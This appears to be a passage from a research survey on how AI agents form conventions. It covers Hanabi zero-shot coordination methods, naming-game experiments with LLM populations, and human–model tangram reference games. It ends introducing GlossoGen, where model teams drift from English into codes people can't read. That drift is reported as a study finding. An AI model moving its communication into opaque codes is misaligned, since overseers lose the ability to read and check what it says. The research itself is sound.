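Experienced players go further with a move they call the finesse. Ann tells Carol that she has a 2. It is the red 2, which nobody can play yet, but Carol will assume it is the white 2, which is playable. Ben, whose turn comes before Carol's, expects her to make this mistake. He concludes that Ann is counting on him to hold the red 1, probably as his newest card, and he plays it. Carol can then play her red 2, so one hint has led to two successful plays. If Ben doesn't know the finesse, Carol plays the red 2 too early and the team loses a life.

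### Private conventions

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. Bard and colleagues reported average two-player scores of 20.64, 22.73 and 23.92 for the self-play methods Rainbow, ACHA and BAD. They also paired ten ACHA agents from separate training runs with one another. Each agent scored 20 or more with its own copy, but scores dropped sharply in mixed pairs, some of which earned almost nothing. One ACHA agent used colour hints to mean that the partner could discard its fourth card. Another used each colour to indicate which card the partner should play.

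Rainbow agents from separate runs, by contrast, learned nearly identical strategies. Bard and colleagues suspect this was partly because Rainbow's memory covers only the last action, which limits how elaborate its codes can be. Rainbow also had the lowest self-play score of the three agents.

Researchers call the pairing of agents from separate training runs cross-play. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents with a method called SAD. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one pair, an agent named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". The twelve agents also differed in network design, which probably widened the gap. In a later test, Hu and colleagues used a published self-play agent whose score fell only from 23.99 to 20.99 when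 its partners were identical except for the random seed.

### The lever game and other-play

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a partner at the first meeting, with no chance to agree on conventions. The agents' designers are allowed to agree on a general training method, but not on what to do in a particular game. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game that has ten levers. Two players who cannot talk each pull one lever, and they get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

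A self-play agent settles on one of the nine levers worth 1 and earns 1 with its copy. Agents from different runs also settle on one of the nine, but they match only one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11. The tenth lever is worth 0.9, and both players can identify it from the rewards alone, so choosing it earns them 0.9 every time.

Mixing the two approaches doesn't help. If both players pull the odd lever with probability q and otherwise choose at random among the nine, their average is

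0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9.

This comes to 0.11 when q is 0, about 0.25 when q is one half, and 0.9 when q is 1. The odd lever would still be the best choice if it paid only 0.12, because it is easy to identify.

Other-play turns this reasoning into a training method. It uses a game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the game essentially unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both give a reward of 1 or swapping two colours in Hanabi. Self-play looks for the strategies π₁ and π₂ with the highest average score J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a symmetry drawn at random. In Hanabi, this means shuffling the colours separately for each player in every training game. If one agent starts using "blue" to mean "discard your first card", its partner may see blue in one game and yellow in the next, so the code doesn't improve the score and disappears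 during training. Conventions based on number hints survive, because shuffling the numbers would change the game.

Hu and colleagues found that other-play raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left its self-play score almost unchanged. But an additional training task, in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable, raised the cross-play score to 17.65 without other-play. Using both raised it to 22.07, so other-play accounts for only part of the improvement.

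The researchers also had 20 members of a board-game club, none of them experts, play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points earned before a team lost its last life. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 deals and worse on three.

Other-play excludes any convention that depends on labels, even one that both partners happen to know, and it requires designers to specify the symmetries. It still allows private codes that treat all labels alike. One agent trained with other-play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. Using every colour hint to mean "play your first card" would also work, but an agent using one code would misread hints from a partner using the other.

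Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that other-play can fail to choose between equally good but incompatible strategies. They fixed this with a tie-breaking rule, but noted that zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

### Reading hints literally

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that needs no list of symmetries. An off-belief learner interprets all past moves as if a random player had made them, but expects everyone to play sensibly from now on.

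Suppose the partner tells the agent at the start of a game that one of its cards is green. A random player would have been just as likely to do this whether the card was a 1 or a 5, so the agent learns only the card's colour. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so, ignoring the cards the agent can see, this one has a 30% chance of being playable. The chance was the same before the hint, because 15 of the 50 cards are 1s. The agent therefore waits to be told the number. If the two players had agreed to name colours only for playable cards, it could have played the card at once.

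An agent that reads hints literally can still learn to give useful ones, because it expects its partner to act on the facts. Hu and colleagues show this with a small game. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch on a lamp with no penalty, take a penalty of 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the pet, or quit for a reward of 1. The pair gain 10 if Bob guesses the pet correctly and lose 10 if he guesses wrongly.

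Self-play agents signal with the lamp, but "on" means cat in about half of the runs and dog in the rest, so they average about zero with a stranger. Off-belief agents give up points to remove the wall and score 5 with any partner trained the same way. Agents trained only to respond to a random partner quit and take 1 point, because they don't expect Bob to use what he sees.

Hu and colleagues proved that their method leads to a single strategy from any given starting assumption about past moves, so in theory separate runs arrive at the same place. They also repeated the procedure. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level 1 agent, which shares useful facts on purpose, and each further level builds on the one before. The last column of the table gives scores with a program trained to imitate human players:

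| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | With human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Other-play** | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| **Off-belief, level 1** | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| **Off-belief, level 2** | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| **Off-belief, level 4** | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Reading moves literally lowers the score by about three points, which the higher levels recover by adding inferences in the same order in every run. At every level, off-belief learning cannot pick up a new convention during a game, because it interprets a partner's moves through a fixed assumption, whatever habits the partner shows. It also works only where players take turns. When players make a single simultaneous choice, it is no different from self-play, so it would not solve the lever game.

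### Language models as strangers

Language models are trained on text about Hanabi and many human conventions before they play their first game. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, the best of which scored around 15. Teams that combined Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini scored between what each model scored with copies of itself, with no sign of the collapse seen in SAD. However, this was only one pairing, and agents that score 11 and 15 have fewer points to lose from a misunderstanding than agents that score 24.

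A harder test is to play with partners that closely follow human habits. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built such partners from more than 100,000 games that people had played online. In two-player games with these partners, the language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43, and 9.91 when its prompt described the players' conventions. Off-belief learning scored 21.04 without any human data. With three players, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 14.5 with or without the description, slightly ahead of every trained agent in the comparison, which did not include off-belief learning. The researchers had the resources for only 100 games with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 1,000 for the other agents.

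*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on nine much simpler tasks, including the cat-and-dog game, to find out why they fail. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither use of the lamp was inherently better and chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on" for dog the natural convention and guessed wrong. Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points that removing the wall would have guaranteed. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall.

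Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made the results worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of trials to removing it in about 5%. In the other trials, it turned the lamp on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing. In a small version of Hanabi, most failures came from a similar mismatch. Often the player who received a hint assumed the human convention that every card pointed out will eventually be played, but the player who gave the hint did not.

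Shared text can also help. In one task, agents that wrote programs to play for them almost always matched letters to numbers in alphabetical order, and earned more than older methods, which would have taken a safe option. But alphabetical order is unreliable because it depends on the language. "Cat" comes before "dog", but in German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat). In a version of the lever game, one lever paid the most, at 1.01, and another had a big red arrow pointing to it. Choosing either lever would have worked if both models had done it, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff.

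Hayler and colleagues tried a remedy that resembles other-play, instructing the models to avoid any signalling convention that could be swapped for an equivalent one. With this instruction, the models consistently removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game, and Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of the nine tasks. The instruction also made agents too cautious, and they kept taking the safe option in games where they could have formed a convention as they played.

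### What a written guide adds

Newer models do much better when they can test their ideas. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), each model had two hours to write a program that would coordinate with independently written partners. The model could test its program only by having it play with copies of itself. In some runs, the model also received a guide to the basic conventions of a group of human players.

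The researchers then paired the finished programs with a bot that follows those conventions to the letter, and with the bots built from human games:

| Model | Rule-following bot, no guide | Rule-following bot, with guide | Human-trained bots, no guide | Human-trained bots, with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 7.42 | 18.54 | 15.53 | 16.92 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 12.38 | 18.21 | 18.60 | 17.75 |
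| **GPT-6 Astra** | 12.09 | 19.98 | 17.02 | 17.87 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 14.87 | 20.25 | 19.34 | 18.17 |

With the guide, Fable's programs scored close to the 21.05 that the rule-following bot gets with a copy of itself. Off-belief learning scored only 5.19 with this bot, although it scored 19.70 with the human-trained ones. Written conventions help a great deal when the partner follows the same text, but they made little consistent difference with the human-trained bots, perhaps because the people whose games those bots were trained on mixed and adapted their conventions as they played.

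Even without the guide, all four models did better with the rule-following bot than off-belief learning did, perhaps partly because they already knew the conventions. When tested on the conventions, the models earned 83% to 89% of the available points for recall, but only 42% to 75% for applying them to example hands. So human text probably helps strangers coordinate, but knowing a convention is not enough if the players apply it differently.

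Memory can't explain all of the improvement. Chirra and colleagues also tested the models on Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game in which self-play agents do badly with strangers. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the game's six kitchen layouts, yet its programs beat every older zero-shot method in cross-play on all six. Programs by different models also worked well together, and the best pairing overall was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1.

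When playing with each other, the programs still scored a few points less than the best trained networks did. The researchers closed this gap by training a network in self-play while rewarding it for choosing the same moves as a program written with the guide. These agents scored about 24 in both self-play and cross-play, and between 21 and 22 with both kinds of bot.

The instructions made a large difference. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest possible self-play score in Overcooked V2, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with their own copies, but whose scores dropped more when they were paired with a stranger.

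## The naming game: how language models settle on one name

Strangers who meet once in Hanabi have to guess each other's conventions, but agents that keep meeting members of the same population can adjust to one another until they all follow the same convention. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models do this using the naming game, which researchers had already run with simple simulated agents and human volunteers.

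### How the game works

A program picks two of 24 agents at random. Each sees a list of ten letters and chooses one without knowing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each then learns what its partner chose. Before its next choice, probably with a new partner, an agent sees a record of its last five interactions and its score over them.

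The prompt describes only a Player 1 and a Player 2 who play each other for 100 rounds, so the agents don't know that a wider population exists. Nothing rewards them for agreeing with anyone outside the pair. The program shuffles the list of letters for every agent at every interaction, which stops agents from matching just by picking the first letter. Each population consists of copies of a single model: Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

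The letters carry no information about the world, and the prompt doesn't mention any object that needs a name. The experiment is therefore closer to the lever game, repeated with changing partners, than to Lewis's signalling game. It tests only how a population settles on one of several equally good options.

All four models settled on one letter, three of them within 15 population rounds. Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. If a population round contains as many pairings as there are agents, as in the team's later work, 15 rounds come to 360 pairings, or about 30 choices per agent. At first several letters were about equally popular, and then one quickly took over. Llama 3 agents also reached agreement in populations of 200 and when they could choose from all 26 letters.

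### Why some letters win more often

Every model's populations settled on certain letters more often than the roughly one run in ten expected if the ten letters were interchangeable, and the favoured letters differed between models. This is partly because agents from some models favour certain letters from the start. When Llama 3 agents could use the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A on their first move, and their populations converged on A. But populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents also had favourites, even though individual agents showed no significant preference among the ten letters. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

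To find its source, they cut the list to two letters, Q and M:

| Model | Single agents choosing M on their first move | Runs in which M won |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3** | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| **Llama 3.1** | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| **Llama 2** | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

Luck cannot explain 40 wins out of 40, but Claude's 26 to 14 split is much weaker evidence of collective bias, because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. For Llama 3, F beat J in only 24 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The claim that collective bias appeared in every model and every pair of names is therefore too strong.

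### A few rounds with Q and M

Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 responds to each short history, which makes it possible to follow the bias as it grows. After a failure, Llama 3.1 nearly always switches to the letter its partner chose. If agent 1 chooses Q and agent 2 chooses M, both lose 50 points. Agent 1 will then choose M 95% of the time, and agent 2 will choose Q 99.5% of the time. If they had matched, each would have kept its letter at least 99% of the time. These tendencies almost cancel out across the population, and agents choose M 48.7% of the time in their second interaction.

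If both agents then meet new partners and fail again, both favour M. Agent 1 has played Q and then M, and each time its partner played the other letter. It now chooses M 55% of the time. Agent 2 has the opposite history and chooses M 85% of the time. If Llama 3.1 treated the two letters alike, that figure would be 45%. An agent that matched on a letter and then failed is also slightly less likely to abandon the letter if it was M (84%) than if it was Q (94%).

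Averaged over the eight most likely histories, agents choose M 56.3% of the time in their third interaction. If they pair up at random, both choose M with a probability of 0.563² = 0.317 and both choose Q with a probability of 0.437² = 0.191, so matches on M are about 1.7 times as common as matches on Q. Because agents almost always repeat a letter that has just matched, M's share grows with each interaction until Q disappears. Without this bias toward M, a chance lead would grow in the same way, as it did for the urn learners, but Q and M would win equally often.

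These figures also show that the statement that single agents have no preference is true only of an agent with an empty memory. Llama 3.1 already favours M when given certain histories, and a tester could find this preference by showing those histories to a single agent. Interaction matters because it produces the histories. A version of Llama 3.1 without chat training also developed a preference, so chat training is not the source of the effect. Given two random strings as names, that version was nearly neutral at first, but by the second interaction it chose one of them 63% of the time.

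### Larger populations

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used this fact to study populations far too large to run with live models. They recorded each of four models' probabilities of choosing either of two words after every possible history of up to five interactions, then simulated agents that followed those probabilities. The simulations agreed closely with runs of the live models.

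The simulations covered eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded. Interaction sometimes strengthened single agents' preferences, sometimes reversed them, and sometimes created preferences that single agents did not have. A single Llama 3.1 agent, for example, prefers "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tend to settle on "gay". Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies. City St George's, the London university where the work was done, says in a statement that "misalignment" in the title means a mismatch between what agents prefer and what their group adopts, not a departure from human values.

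The winning name becomes more predictable as the population grows. Flint and colleagues reported that when GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs in the smallest populations shown and 100% in the largest. A lead gained by chance matters less in a large population, so the bias in the model's responses decides the result. The population size at which one word always won ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

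This raises doubt about whether the outcome is a convention, since a convention could have turned out differently. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that above the threshold, populations that start from the same conditions never reach the alternative, even when it would be stable once established. The same behaviour could then count as a norm in a small population but not in a large one.

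### How many holdouts it takes

A convention that has formed can still be overturned. Ashery and colleagues started populations in which every agent remembered only successful matches on one letter, and then added agents that always chose the other letter, whatever happened. Such agents are a committed minority. The table gives the smallest number that converted the whole population:

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
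|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3** | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| **Llama 3.1** | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| **Llama 2** | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

With fewer committed agents, the population stayed in a mixed state. Overturning the favoured letter usually took more committed agents, and for Llama 2 it took a majority. An experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%, which is close to Claude's figure but is a poor guide to the other models. The models' figures are also rough, because the test allowed most of them 30 population rounds and a smaller group might have succeeded with more time. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs with a shorter memory.

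*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports a replication with twelve small open models, in which the thresholds were similarly scattered. Two models tipped when 20% of the population was committed, five needed 30% or more, and another two did not tip with committed groups of up to 40%. No threshold fell within the human range of 21% to 25%.

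### Populations of different models

All these populations consisted of copies of one model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead mixed three models from the same family, with eight agents of each. They gave each model its own meaningless five-letter label and filled its agents' memories with 20 copies of that label. In each interaction, one agent said a label and another replaced the oldest entry in its memory with that label.

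In all seven families tested, the strongest model's label won most often. When only two models took part, the larger one won 81% of runs in the Claude 5 family and 67% in the GPT-5 family. Three models of similar size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, not far from the one third expected by chance.

Minegishi and colleagues think larger models win because they repeat the most common label in their memory more consistently, while smaller models drift. They describe this with an equation in which xₖ is the share of the population's choices that go to label k, and wₖ is the strength with which the model that introduced the label sticks to the majority:

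dxₖ/dτ = xₖ (wₖxₖ − Σ wₗxₗ²).

One unit of the time τ is about the time an agent takes to replace its whole memory. For the three Gemma 4 models, the estimated strengths were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52, from largest to smallest. At the start every share is 1/3, so the sum is (3.44 + 3.19 + 2.52)/9 = 1.017. The largest model's label then grows by 1/3 × (3.44/3 − 1.017), or 4.3 percentage points per unit of time. The middle model's label gains 1.6 points and the smallest model's label loses 5.9. The leading label's advantage grows as it spreads. It won 78% of runs.

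The researchers estimated these strengths from the same runs that the equation describes, so the agreement is not an independent test. They leave open whether anyone could measure a model's strength beforehand and predict which agents will steer a mixed group.

### Convention or familiar strategy?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the original experiment shows conventions emerging. In the classical naming game, each agent keeps a list of words and, after a match, deletes every word except the matched one. They found the same rule in the experiment's code, where it makes further matches on that word more likely whatever the model does. They also object that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games. When they described the set-up to 14 models, ten times each, most identified it as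 a coordination game and gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match. Fewer predicted that play would converge on one choice.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), the original team, responded with *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They defend the deletion rule as a standard part of the game and note that it treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why some names win more often. When they asked models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, the models always answered one opponent. Repeating the first successful letter works well with a single partner, but in a population it would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. Agents that rigidly followed this strategy would also not yield to a committed minority.

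Their best evidence against a memorised strategy is the zero in the table of committed minorities. Llama 3.1 agents that remembered only successful matches on Q moved to M without outside pressure, although the first to switch would have lost points. No textbook strategy for a coordination game includes such a move. But the move also counts against calling Q a convention among these agents, because people keep to a convention when everyone else does. A learned preference for M that appears only in certain contexts explains the behaviour better than a memorised strategy or a convention.

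Later experiments show that agreement needs neither the deletion rule nor a reward. Flint and colleagues simulated agents that had only a memory of past choices, with no word list to prune, and the agents usually converged. Minegishi's prompt mentioned neither points nor a goal of agreement, yet the populations still agreed. A model that tends to repeat whatever is most common in its recent context will produce agreement without representing what the group is doing.

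Shared preferences can make the process even faster. In Bin Tareaf's replication, ten of the twelve models formed conventions, six of them as early as the test could detect. For the five of these six whose records survived, both agents chose the first name in the list in every one of the first twenty interactions. Every agent had seen the names in the same order, a flaw the original experiment avoided. When each agent got its own order, the same five models needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50 but still converged on one name, so they shared a preference for the name itself as well as for its position.

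The models' behaviour also depended on details that should not matter. Presenting the agents' character description as a table instead of a sentence cut one model's rate of agreement from 90% to zero. When Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs to reward agents for choosing different names, conventions still formed, which is hard to explain if the agents were coordinating to earn points.

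## The tangram game: conventions that models share with each other but not with people

Most words have to refer to something in the world, unlike the letters in the naming game, and two partners may see the same thing differently. Psychologists study how people cope with this in picture reference games. One player, the director, describes a picture, and the other, the matcher, has to find it in a set. The pictures are often tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple geometric shapes, which have no standard names.

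When the same figures recur, human partners soon shorten "the one that looks like an orange dinosaur" to "the dinosaur". Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two partners about how to think of an object. It is a signalling convention for those two people, and another pair may choose a different name. The agreement seems to extend beyond the name. In a study with 302 participants, Hawkins (2025) found that partners who had agreed on names for some tangrams also described other tangrams more similarly, although they had never discussed them.

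### Human, model and mixed pairs

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared human pairs, pairs of GPT-5 agents, and mixed pairs. Both players saw the same ten humanlike tangrams. On each turn, the director sent a description of the target figure, the matcher chose a figure, and both then learned the target and the matcher's choice. They swapped roles every turn. The game had five blocks of ten turns, and each figure was the target once per block. GPT-5 got the same instructions as the people, plus rules for formatting its answers. Nobody told the people whether their partner was human.

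| | Human pairs | GPT-5 pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct at the start** | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| **Correct at the end** | 93% | 99% | about 70% |
| **Words per message at the end** | 6 (from 20) | 56 (from 58) | about 30 |
| **Descriptions by analogy ("the ice skater")** | 68% | 5% | 24% |
| **Descriptions by geometry** | 12% | 38% | 23% |
| **Descriptions using both** | 13% | 57% | 52% |

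The GPT-5 pairs' poor start shows that copies of a model do not automatically understand each other's first descriptions. After one block of feedback, the pairs reached 86%, and by the fourth block they made almost no mistakes. By contrast, *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* reports that pairs of agents running five earlier models stayed between 10% and 30% over six rounds. GPT-5's messages hardly got shorter, but nothing in the game gave it an incentive to shorten them.

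Jones and colleagues measured how much partners reused each other's words by comparing successive descriptions of the same figure and dividing the number of different words that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. By the last block, human pairs scored 0.43, mixed pairs 0.30, and GPT-5 pairs about twice as high as human pairs. But shortening a description lowers the score even when the director keeps the agreed name. Cutting "leaping dancer on one leg" to "leaping dancer" scores 2/5, or 0.4, while repeating a 57-word description exactly scores 1. The GPT-5 pairs' higher score is therefore poor evidence that they kept to their agreements better than people did.

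Directors usually reused more of a description if it had worked the last time. But when GPT-5 described figures to a person, success made no significant difference to how much it reused. Jones and colleagues suggest this may help explain why mixed pairs did so badly.

### A prompt for short, humanlike descriptions

The people may have been struggling with the long lists of triangles, so in a second experiment Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its messages very short, and shorten them further as the game went on. They adjusted this prompt in games between copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions looked human. GPT-5 might first describe a figure as a leaping dancer, with details about its head, arms and legs, and by the end call it just "leaping dancer".

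With this prompt, messages in mixed pairs were about as short as those in human pairs, and 53% of descriptions relied on analogy. GPT-5 also began to reuse descriptions that had worked. Of the people who played with it, 59% thought their partner was human, up from 12% under the original prompt. But accuracy improved only slightly, and mixed pairs still did much worse than human pairs. Two GPT-5 agents with the same prompt were very accurate with short messages, so the model could use short names consistently when its partner was a copy.

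### Whether partners need to see the figures alike

Jones and colleagues infer that partners need shared interpretive biases, meaning similar tendencies in how they see a figure and interpret a description. On this view, the ability to form conventions belongs to the pair rather than to either partner. Two copies of GPT-5 have the same architecture, training data and prompt, so even when one misunderstands the other's first description, it may still see the figure similarly enough to build on the correction.

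Models seem to be worse than people at interpreting human descriptions of tangrams. Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, gave four openly available models descriptions from human games and asked them to choose among 12 figures. When the models were not shown earlier turns, they did only slightly better than the 8% expected by chance. People who had not taken part in the games did well from the start, and how difficult a description was for them was only weakly related to how difficult it was for the models.

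However, the models reached about 80% once they could read earlier turns from the same game with the correct answers. Turns from other pairs' games raised accuracy only to 30–50%, so the models had learned names specific to one human pair. Different biases therefore make the start harder but do not rule out learning a partner's names. GPT-5 and its human partners may have failed to catch up because they had to learn from a record full of their own misunderstandings, while the models in this test learned from a record of people who understood each other.

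Mixed pairs do better when the items are unambiguous. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) taught people and the language model Llama 3 the same 15 invented words for items that differed in shape, colour and number. The model received these attributes as text, so it did not have to interpret a picture. Mixed pairs then developed vocabularies that worked reliably and resembled those of human pairs more than those of model pairs. This supports the idea that mixed pairs fail at tangrams because the partners interpret the figures differently. However, these pairs also started with 15 shared words, which Jones's pairs did not have.

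Training can narrow the gap too. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) started with a model that could not describe different tangrams distinctly, and trained the part that processes images on human descriptions. The model then practised with a simulated listener, and training favoured the shortest description of each figure that the listener understood. In later games with people, the model's messages became 29% shorter over the game while the listeners' success rose by 27%. These games were easier than Jones's because they had only four figures and the model always described them. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) instead trained models on examples of people shortening their expressions. Those models improved but remained below human level.

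People may also behave differently when they think their partner is a machine. In the first tangram experiment, 83% of those playing with GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, and people sent it longer messages than they sent to other people. Older studies reviewed in *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) found that people copied a supposed computer's wording more than a person's, but a recent study of speech found that they copied an artificial partner's sentence structure less than a person's. Believing that the partner is a machine can't be the main explanation for Jones's result, because the gap remained when most people believed GPT-5 was human.

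Timing is harder to rule out. The humanlike prompt told GPT-5 to shorten its descriptions as the game progressed, but a short name like "leaping dancer" helps only if the partner already knows which figure it refers to, and a partner who still sees a bird may not. The second experiment shows that brevity and analogies are not enough, but GPT-5 might have done better if it had waited for evidence that its partner understood its descriptions before shortening them.

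### Baskets instead of tangrams

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no such conventions even between copies of a model. A director described 12 baskets in order, and a matcher had to find them among 18. The partners could chat freely and kept the same roles for four rounds. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%, while that of GPT-5.2 pairs fell from 92% to 77%. The model pairs used about three times as many words as people at the start and did not use fewer in later rounds. Their directors sometimes lost track of the order or described the wrong basket.

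Mixed pairs had trouble whichever partner directed. When GPT-5.2 directed, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. Pairs with a human director started with the lowest accuracy of any group and did not improve. In one game, GPT-5.2 kept asking a human director whether a rabbit-shaped basket had little feet. The director started mentioning the feet, and by the last round had shortened the description to "the front facing rabbit with feet". GPT-5.2 confirmed it as the front-facing rabbit with red eyes and little feet. People also did much of the adapting in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). They adopted GPT-4.1's labels for puzzle pieces but still had to keep correcting misunderstandings.

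Researchers from both teams then tried to explain why their results differed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) tested two prompts on pairs of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 agents in the basket game. Agents told to be concise but informative stayed verbose. Telling them to use only one or two words in later rounds cut the total word count by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5. With this prompt, the GPT-5.5 pairs ended up using fewer than three words per basket, with 97.5% accuracy.

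The researchers conclude that the prompts explain the disagreement. The prompts do explain the difference in message length, but not the difference in accuracy, because Jones's GPT-5 pairs reached 99% accuracy in the first experiment without being told to be brief. Memory is a more likely reason for the difference in accuracy. In the original basket study, agents could reread earlier conversations but not see the pictures from earlier rounds. Agents in Jones's experiment and in the joint study could also see the earlier pictures, so they could check which description had gone with which object. In the joint study, accuracy was high under both prompts.

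Reasoning may matter too. Zeng and colleagues switched it off in GPT-5.2 to keep the conversation quick, whereas Jones's GPT-5 used a low setting. When they tried higher settings, accuracy in the final round was between 92% and 100%, although they ran each setting only once or twice. Several things changed at once in the joint study, including software corrections, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from memory.

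### Similar words without a shared history

Two copies of a model might use the same words for a figure even if they had never played together. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, using 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents and recordings of 42 human pairs. They built "pseudo-pairs" by combining rounds from two different pairs about the same figure at a similar stage of the game, so the contributors had usually played for about as long, but not with each other. If partners share words because they have agreed on them, pseudo-pairs should share fewer than real pairs.

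Among people, the odds that a turn contained an expression shared by both partners were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in pseudo-pairs. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained one in both real pairs and pseudo-pairs. GPT-5 also shortened its descriptions very little, from 72 words to 69 by the second time a figure came up, while people shortened theirs from 29 to 15.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents coordinated without conceptual pacts. The comparison with people makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, and almost any two descriptions of that length will share an expression, so the measure could hardly detect a pact. The agents also described each figure less than twice on average, compared with nearly four times for people, because a game ended as soon as an agent revealed a label it was meant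 to keep secret.

The three studies also gave model pairs quite different tasks:

| | Jones | Zeng, original basket study | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pictures** | 10 humanlike tangrams | 12 baskets among 18 | 20 tangram pieces in various colours |
| **Roles** | Swap every turn | Fixed | Swap after a correct guess |
| **Model and reasoning** | GPT-5, low | GPT-5.2, off | GPT-5, high |
| **Earlier pictures available** | Yes | No | Yes |
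| **Accuracy of model pairs** | 56% to 99% | 92% to 77% | 95% overall, falling over time |

In Wang's game, a full description that included the colour often worked without any earlier agreement. Jones's pairs started at 56%, so their later success must have depended on what they learned during the game. They may have formed agreements with a particular partner, or learned which details distinguish ten similar figures, in which case another experienced copy would understand them just as well. Swapping partners between GPT-5 pairs late in the game would help distinguish these explanations.

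Agents that meet outside the laboratory will often run on different models. Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and with Claude Opus 4.5 in the basket game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 had finished at 77%. The pairs with Gemini finished at 50%, and the pairs with Claude finished at 8% when GPT-5.2 directed and 63% when Claude did. Each combination had at most two runs, so these figures are rough, but they fit the idea that partners need similar biases.

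## GlossoGen: teams of models that drift away from English

The GPT-5 pairs kept writing descriptions of more than 50 words in the tangram game, where long messages carried no penalty. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) put language models in situations where long messages do harm, and saw teams of them switch from English to codes that people can't read. GlossoGen is an open-source platform for building such situations. Its agents run in a sealed environment where, by default, they can't execute code or contact anything outside. The platform records everything they do, so researchers can replay and repeat a run.

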